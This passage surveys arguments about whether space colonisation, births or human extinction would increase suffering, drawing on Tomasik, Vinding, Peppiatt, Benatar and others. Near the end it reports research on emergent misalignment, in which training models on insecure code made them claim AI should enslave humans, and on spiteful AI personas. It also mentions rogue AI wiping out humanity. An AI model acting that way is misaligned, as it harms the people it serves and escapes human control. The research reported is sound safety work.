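Ćirković was replying to the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who argued in 2018 that settling space would lead to endless conflict. In Torres's view, colonists on distant worlds would develop into different species with different cultures and values. No government could police them across such distances, so each civilisation would live in fear of the others, as people do in Thomas Hobbes's account of life without a state. Torres concluded in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, published in Nautilus, that colonisation could make humanity's annihilation more likely. Advocates of expansion often want to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome, but Torres prefers a "maximin" rule, defined in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) as seeking the best worst-case outcome. Torres thinks this rule counts decisively against colonisation.

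The point about government has some support. Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on the history of empires, that a state can hold together only if messages cross it within about three months. A message can reach Mars well within that limit, but would take at least 4.2 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun.

Ćirković answers that aggression is a product of natural selection and that minds no longer shaped by it would probably leave aggression behind. He also thinks interstellar war would rarely be worthwhile. Defenders would have an enormous advantage over a fleet that had spent years in transit, they could destroy whatever the attackers had come for, and the attackers could take any of billions of undefended stars instead. A weapon that could destroy the Milky Way would need at least enough energy to pull its stars apart, which is more than 3,000 suns would release if their mass were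 converted entirely into energy. He adds that people on Earth will grow more diverse as well, so anyone who fears diversity in space has the same reason to suppress it here.

Ćirković's argument is strongest against wars of conquest. A civilisation that expects to be attacked could strike first without any inherited aggression or anything to steal, and Ćirković grants that goals and ideologies could still clash after civilisations stop being biological. But he is right that Torres's worries have little to do with a settlement on Mars. Tomasik's case does not depend on war, because peaceful civilisations could also run simulations that contain suffering.

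### Tomasik's estimate

Tomasik also has an argument from energy that covers many of these scenarios. Life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a spacefaring civilisation could capture far more and use it to run minds. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a civilisation that used a thousandth of that output would have about two million times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Total suffering would rise unless the civilisation produced far less suffering per unit of energy than nature does. Tomasik thinks suffering would rise even if every planet in reach already held suffering animals and the colonists were determined to rescue them.

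The argument shows how much suffering a civilisation could produce, but not how much it would. Pain evolved without anyone choosing it, but engineers might be able to choose whether the minds they build feel it. If those minds never suffered, using more energy would not increase total suffering.

Tomasik estimates a probability of about 70 per cent that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. The figure is a personal judgement from an essay that Tomasik began in 2011 and last updated in July 2019. It doesn't count happiness, which Tomasik says colonisation would plausibly increase too. Someone could therefore accept the estimate and still want humanity to colonise space.

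The figure is surprisingly low in one way. Gottlieb remarks that adding vast numbers of beings will almost trivially add suffering, since nearly every life contains some, and therefore counts a future as a catastrophe only if lives in it go much worse. Tomasik's remaining 30 per cent reflects ways colonists might prevent suffering, for example by arriving before crueller aliens or by discovering suffering where nobody had thought to look.

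### Vinding's case against colonisation

Vinding opposes space colonisation because of the expected suffering, but does not claim that a terrible future is the most likely one. Vinding estimates, from Bostrom's figures, that space could hold more than ten million times as much suffering as the Earth ever could. Even a 1 per cent chance of that much suffering would make the expected amount 100,000 times the most that the Earth could hold.

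Vinding thinks the chance that humanity will multiply suffering by colonising space is not negligible, because humanity would only have to colonise space on a large scale and care too little about suffering when it does. People already have serious plans to settle Mars, and factory farming shows how much suffering they will tolerate when it is useful to them.

Happiness could grow by the same factor, so this calculation alone is not enough to conclude that colonisation would be bad. Vinding therefore asks whether extremely happy lives for 99.999999 per cent of a population of 10³² could justify lives of extreme suffering for the other 10²⁴. That is about 100 million happy lives for each life of extreme suffering, a far better ratio than Vinding expects. Anyone who thinks a smaller number of happy lives can outweigh one such life should say yes. Vinding says no, and calls this the "astronomical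 atrocity problem".

Vinding warns against judging space colonisation by scaling up everyday trade-offs between happiness and suffering. People readily accept a dull ache for a good holiday, but the ache is mild and the same person gets the holiday. With space colonisation, the suffering is extreme and falls on people other than those who benefit. Vinding also mentions the view that additional happiness matters less as happiness accumulates, while additional suffering matters no less as suffering accumulates. On that view, a trade that seems fair on one planet could become unacceptable across a galaxy, even at the same ratio of happiness to suffering.

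Vinding does not recommend fighting every space programme, since discouraging only the compassionate could leave space to people who care less.

### Whether colonisation can wait

Caleb Peppiatt, in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), offers a more cautious argument, developed during a research internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering. Peppiatt holds that we ought not to do something now if it meets four conditions:

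1. It is effectively irreversible.
2. It carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe.
3. Nobody can reliably prevent that catastrophe under present conditions.
4. We can postpone it without giving up comparable benefits.

Peppiatt thinks starting to colonise other star systems meets all four. Peppiatt's examples, given in a discussion of *The Case Against The Stars*, were seeding distant worlds with microbes, founding independent colonies that can expand further, and launching von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves. Peppiatt treats settlement within the Solar System differently because people could probably govern it more reliably.

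Unlike Vinding's case, this argument does not require a high exchange rate. People who expect the future to be good on balance can still want to avoid an irreversible disaster, provided that they lose little by waiting. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth condition.

Bostrom estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying colonisation by more than 10 million years. At his rate of 10¹³ potential lives lost per second of delay, waiting a century would forgo about 3 × 10²² lives, but by the same reckoning that loss is very small compared with what is at stake. Someone who shares Bostrom's values could therefore easily accept a century's delay in return for a safer start.

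What might happen during the delay matters more than the delay itself. On Bostrom's figures, if a century confined to Earth raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point, that would be 100,000 times as bad as the delay. Colonies that a single disaster could not reach would offer some protection, and settlements in the Solar System, which Peppiatt's argument does not rule out, could provide part of it. Gottlieb notes that this reason for colonising space does not require starting now, unless we live in an unusually dangerous period. Ćirković would add that an alien civilisation might take the resources first, though waiting a century makes little difference to that risk.

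The fourth condition therefore looks reasonable if the wait is short. But Peppiatt wants humanity to wait until it can reliably prevent the suffering, which could take far longer than a century. Nobody knows how to guarantee the conduct of a colony light-years away, where the settlers' descendants may not be human. If no such guarantee is possible, the wait would never end, and people who expect the future to be good would lose all the benefits they are supposed to keep under the fourth condition.

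## Whether having fewer children or ending humanity would reduce suffering

Peppiatt would keep humanity near the Sun until it can reliably prevent suffering elsewhere. Benatar would welcome humanity's gradual disappearance. Vinding and Tomasik don't recommend campaigning against births, even though nobody would settle other stars if people stopped having children. They think such a campaign could even increase suffering.

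### One birth fewer

Vinding borrows the phrase "suspicious convergence" from Gregory Lewis, who warned in 2016 against assuming that the best way to achieve one aim is also the best way to achieve another. In Lewis's example, Oliver says donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver says the opera is best for that too. Vinding thinks we should be equally wary when someone who wants to reduce suffering for all sentient beings concludes that the best way is to persuade people not to have children.

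Whether one fewer birth reduces suffering depends partly on how it affects wild animals. Benatar counts the suffering of animals whose habitat people destroy. But habitat loss also means fewer wild animals come into existence, and Vinding criticizes Benatar for leaving out the suffering this prevents. Tomasik thinks it plausible that encouraging smaller families increases suffering overall.

The omission could matter because wild animals far outnumber farmed ones. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, there are 3 or 4 farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish for every living human, but about 10,000 wild vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders. If an extra person adds an average share of farmed animals, about 17, but displaces more than 17 wild vertebrates, fewer vertebrates will be alive. Seventeen is less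 than 0.2 per cent of the wild vertebrates per person.

Counting animals doesn't measure how much they suffer. A hen on a factory farm may suffer far more than a typical wild bird, and the answer could also change if insects can feel. Averages are also a poor guide to the effect of one additional person, who might eat no meat or live on newly cleared land. Vinding admits that the analysis is incomplete. The analysis gives reason to doubt that fewer births would reduce suffering, but doesn't establish that more births would.

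Benatar's main argument concerns harm to the child, so it does not depend on how humans affect other animals. His misanthropic argument, that we should not create members of such a destructive species, is more vulnerable, because human destruction may also prevent some suffering. He could answer that causing harm is wrong even if it happens to prevent other harm, just as we would not excuse an arsonist because fewer animals will be born in the burnt forest. But this answer is about wrongdoing, and would not persuade someone whose aim is to minimise total suffering.

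Vinding thinks the long-term influence of antinatalist ideas probably matters more than their direct effects. Antinatalists may do some good by drawing attention to suffering, but there are so many ways to influence the future that it would be a remarkable coincidence if campaigning against births were the best. The same argument could be made against any favourite intervention. Vinding suggests that antinatalists concentrate on wild animals, and noted in a 2017 book that more than 99 per cent of sentient beings live in the wild.

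### Who would have the children

In a commentary dated 2007 and 2017 on Benatar's book, Pearce argued that antinatalism is self-defeating. People who act on it have no children, so they do not pass on any inherited tendency to find it persuasive. If 99 per cent of couples had one child each, the other 1 per cent had three, and all children copied their parents, the large group would halve each generation while the small group grew by half. After five generations, the small group would be the majority, and the population, down to about a tenth of its original size, would be about to grow again.

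Children often disagree with their parents. If antinatalists were equally likely to come from any kind of family, selection would not make antinatalism rarer, and persuasion could keep birth rates low indefinitely. But extinction requires almost everyone to have no children, and even a weak tendency for children to take after their parents would make that harder to achieve.

Pearce admires people who choose not to have children so as to avoid creating suffering, but he doesn't think they can solve the problem that way. He prefers his plan to engineer suffering out of sentient life, because natural selection need not work against happy people who have children. For wild animals, the plan relies partly on gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a population. Only humans could carry out the plan, so Pearce thinks their survival is vital.

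In a 2015 essay, Vinding likewise argued for engaging with the world. He addressed negative utilitarians in particular because they might seem to have the most reason to welcome humanity's disappearance.

Benatar is much less hopeful that humans will help. He thinks humanity's record gives us no reason to see ourselves as great mitigators of suffering, and he calls the idea hubris. Factory farming is evidence for his view. But to show that extinction would be better, he would also have to compare the likely effects of human actions with what would happen to animals if humans were gone.

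### Ending all sentient life

Efilists, who take their name from "life" spelled backwards, think all sentient life should end. Their view grew out of YouTube videos by a man who calls himself Inmendham. They often discuss an imaginary "Big Red Button" that would end all life at once. Human extinction alone would leave nearly all sentient beings alive, so efilists ask whether humans have a duty to end animal suffering before going extinct, even if that means ending the animals' lives.

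Most other antinatalists find this abhorrent. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, wants people to stop breeding so that the rest of nature can recover. The philosopher Patricia MacCormack also wants humans to disappear for the sake of other animals, and both she and Knight accuse efilists of hubris. The philosopher Matti Häyry favours human extinction only if people choose it without coercion or manipulation. He would not try to reduce births among wild animals until we know more about the methods and their effects.

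Even these antinatalists have difficulty avoiding force altogether. Knight would phase out domestic animals before humans disappear, and MacCormack has proposed sterilising all the animals people now exploit. The animals cannot consent to either. Häyry accepts that ending their reproduction would be involuntary, but points out that continuing it would be too.

Benatar rejects killing as a way to bring about extinction because beings who already exist have an interest in continuing to exist. Häyry tested this view with a story about Marzipan, a healthy guinea pig whose owner is the last human alive. The owner is dying, and Marzipan will eventually be miserable alone. Häyry expected Benatar to approve of killing her painlessly. Benatar said he would if she were already suffering unspeakably, but he found the case harder because she still had a significant period of normal life ahead.

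Benatar leaves some room for intervening in nature. If antinatalism means that it is wrong to create sentient beings, it does not usually apply to wild animals, since they are not moral agents. If it means that coming into existence has negative value, he says, it would be better if wild animals did not procreate, and there is some reason to prevent it unless there are stronger reasons not to interfere. But preventing births is different from killing, so this does not commit him to efilism.

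People who care only about total suffering also have practical reasons to reject violence. It would turn the public against their cause and betray people with other values. It might also fail to end humanity and instead leave a more brutal civilisation that still reached space.

### What would follow human extinction

If humans died out, other animals could live on Earth for hundreds of millions of years. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that some of them might evolve into a new technological species and colonise space, or aliens might settle the region that humans would have settled. They expect either outcome to be worse by our standards than human colonisation, because our values depend partly on human culture and the human brain. If an uncontrolled AI wiped out humanity, it would probably colonise space itself.

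Tomasik calculates how likely alien colonisation would have to be to justify humans colonising a region of space first. Suppose human colonisation is worth −0.5 and alien colonisation −1, because humans are more compassionate than the average civilisation. Let P be the probability that aliens colonise the region if humans don't. The expected value if humans don't colonise it is −P, so humans should go first only if −0.5 > −P, which means P > 0.5.

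This assumes that human values will control the colonisation. Let Q be the probability that they lose control, perhaps to a rogue AI, and suppose the result would be as bad as alien colonisation. The expected value of going first is then

−1 × Q − 0.5 × (1 − Q) = −0.5 − 0.5Q.

If Q is 0.5, this comes to −0.75, so humans should go first only if P exceeds 0.75. Tomasik suspects that 0.5 is too low for Q, and at 0.8 the threshold would be 0.9. He finds it hard to justify a P above 0.75 because we know so little about why we have seen no aliens.

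Aliens could lose control of their AI too. Tomasik therefore repeats the calculation, assuming that both civilisations face the same risk and that a rogue AI could be better or worse than aliens. If Q is 0.5, P must exceed 0.5 even if a rogue AI would cause no suffering. If a rogue AI would be ten times as bad as aliens, P must exceed about 0.95.

These thresholds all assume that aliens would be twice as bad as humans. If aliens were five times as bad and humans were sure to keep control, P would only need to exceed 0.2. But Tomasik also thinks human colonisation might be worse than alien colonisation, because minds that humans create are more likely to resemble ours and so to suffer in ways we recognise. Aliens might also arrive much later and reach less of the universe, which would limit the suffering they could cause.

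The calculation compares colonising space with leaving it alone, so we can't use it to decide how many children to have. Humanity could colonise space or stay on Earth with a population of either one billion or ten billion.

### Whether survival is worth securing

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that efforts to prevent human extinction have positive expected value on most views that judge actions by their consequences. They think powerful future people or machines will probably want some of the things we would want after careful reflection. These future people or machines may also want things we consider neutral, but are very unlikely to want exactly what we consider bad. What they do deliberately should therefore do more good than harm, and much of the harm would be a side effect, as it is in factory farming.

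Someone who gives priority to reducing suffering could accept all this and still reject the conclusion. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that, on strongly suffering-focused views, space colonisation is bad if the universe is otherwise empty.

One argument for colonising space is that it may already contain suffering, which future people might discover and relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that this benefit could outweigh the harm of colonisation, assuming that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic aims as to opposing ones. If the ratio is only 10, the estimated harm exceeds the benefit. The lower ratio is not far-fetched if we count only efforts that actually reduce suffering, because many well-meaning people want to spread life.

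Wild animals on Earth seem the most obvious candidates for human help, but human survival could also create more wild-animal suffering. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that humans will spread wildlife, or simulations of it, on the scale of a million Earth-sized planets. That adds one Earth's worth of wild-animal suffering in expectation (10⁻⁶ × 10⁶ = 1). Humans could remove at most the same amount on Earth, so on these figures their survival would at best break even for wild animals.

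Brauner and Grosse-Holz have a better argument, which is that efforts to prevent extinction from pandemics or nuclear war also prevent disasters that humanity would survive but that could leave people with worse values and a dangerous arms race. They judge that even on the view most hostile to their case, targeted work against extinction would look "somewhat unexciting or neutral". Someone who holds that view might do better to promote peace and cooperation directly, but would have little reason to oppose the work.

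Some people think humanity should survive because our descendants can decide whether to colonise space once they know more. If they find that it would be bad, they can stay on Earth, whereas extinction would remove the choice. The benefit of keeping a choice open is called option value.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option value is fairly small. Our descendants would have to judge better than we can, act on that judgement despite economic pressure, and stop every group from leaving. Descendants good enough to do all this would probably have colonised space relatively humanely anyway. Suppose wise and indifferent descendants are equally likely, and colonisation would be worth −1 under the wise and −10 under the indifferent. The wise would call it off, avoiding an expected loss of 0.5, but the indifferent would go ahead, causing an expected loss of 5. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's own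 model, with a 90 per cent chance that the future's value lies between −0.9 and 0.9, option value came to only 0.07. Tomasik is similarly doubtful, because he thinks most people who discovered an enormous new source of computing power would probably use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

Perhaps we should stop trying to weigh effects that we understand so poorly. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025; abstract on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page), Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton and colleagues propose setting aside beneficiaries for whom we have no idea which option is best. They think this favours near-term causes over longtermist ones. It would simplify the question about births, but we would still have to decide whether we know enough about the effects on wild animals to count them.

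### Bargaining with supporters of expansion

Tomasik expects space colonisation to increase suffering but advises against trying to stop it. He argues that someone will probably continue developing the technology, and that those who do will eventually hold most of the world's power. Opponents have a very small chance of preventing all the suffering, while a compromise has a better chance of preventing some of it. For example, a 50 per cent chance of preventing a tenth of the suffering is worth more than a 1 per cent chance of preventing all of it, because the expected reduction is 5 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

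In Tomasik's compromise, suffering reducers would let others pursue their plans in space in return for precautions against suffering, such as not spreading wildlife. Donors on opposite sides could also cancel their opposing donations and fund a project they both support. Tomasik compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating. In Robert Axelrod's tournaments, the best strategies were never the first to betray. Tomasik would still allow temporary retaliation if the other side made no concessions.

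Hostility could also damage the movement's reputation and make people less willing to listen to its concerns. Tomasik initially resisted Carl Shulman's case for cooperation but came to agree with it.

Supporters of expansion may have little reason to bargain with a small group that cannot stop them, especially if, as Tomasik argues, these supporters will hold most of the power. But nearly everyone already cares about preventing suffering, so they may accept precautions that require only small sacrifices, though they would be less likely to make large ones.

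Vinding also favours cooperation, because future conflicts are one of the main ways the worst outcomes could happen. The Center on Long-Term Risk works on such conflicts between AI systems, and its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes two lines of research.

One concerns "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how parties bargain that make all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, two countries on the verge of war over an island might agree to a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the island as it would have had in the war. Neither would lose its bargaining advantage, and they would avoid the deaths. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from April 2026, accepts that AI systems will probably use such methods by default, but warns that the systems or the people involved might rule them out by mistake. The center has begun testing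 whether current models would make commitments that rule them out.

The other line concerns AI "personas", the sets of related character traits that a language model can display. In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the center worries that a powerful AI with sadistic or spiteful traits could produce something much worse than the destruction of everything valuable. The center used to focus on suffering from conflict, but now also considers other motives for causing it. Its researchers and their collaborators found that training models to write insecure computer code could make them malicious on unrelated subjects, such as by claiming that AI should enslave humans. The center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* also describes unpublished research on whether training models in games where one player's gain is another's loss makes them spiteful.

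By the summer of 2026 the center had decided to narrow the persona research to malevolent personas. It reported that a shortage of researchers was holding back its bargaining work, and planned a four-week course that August to train more.
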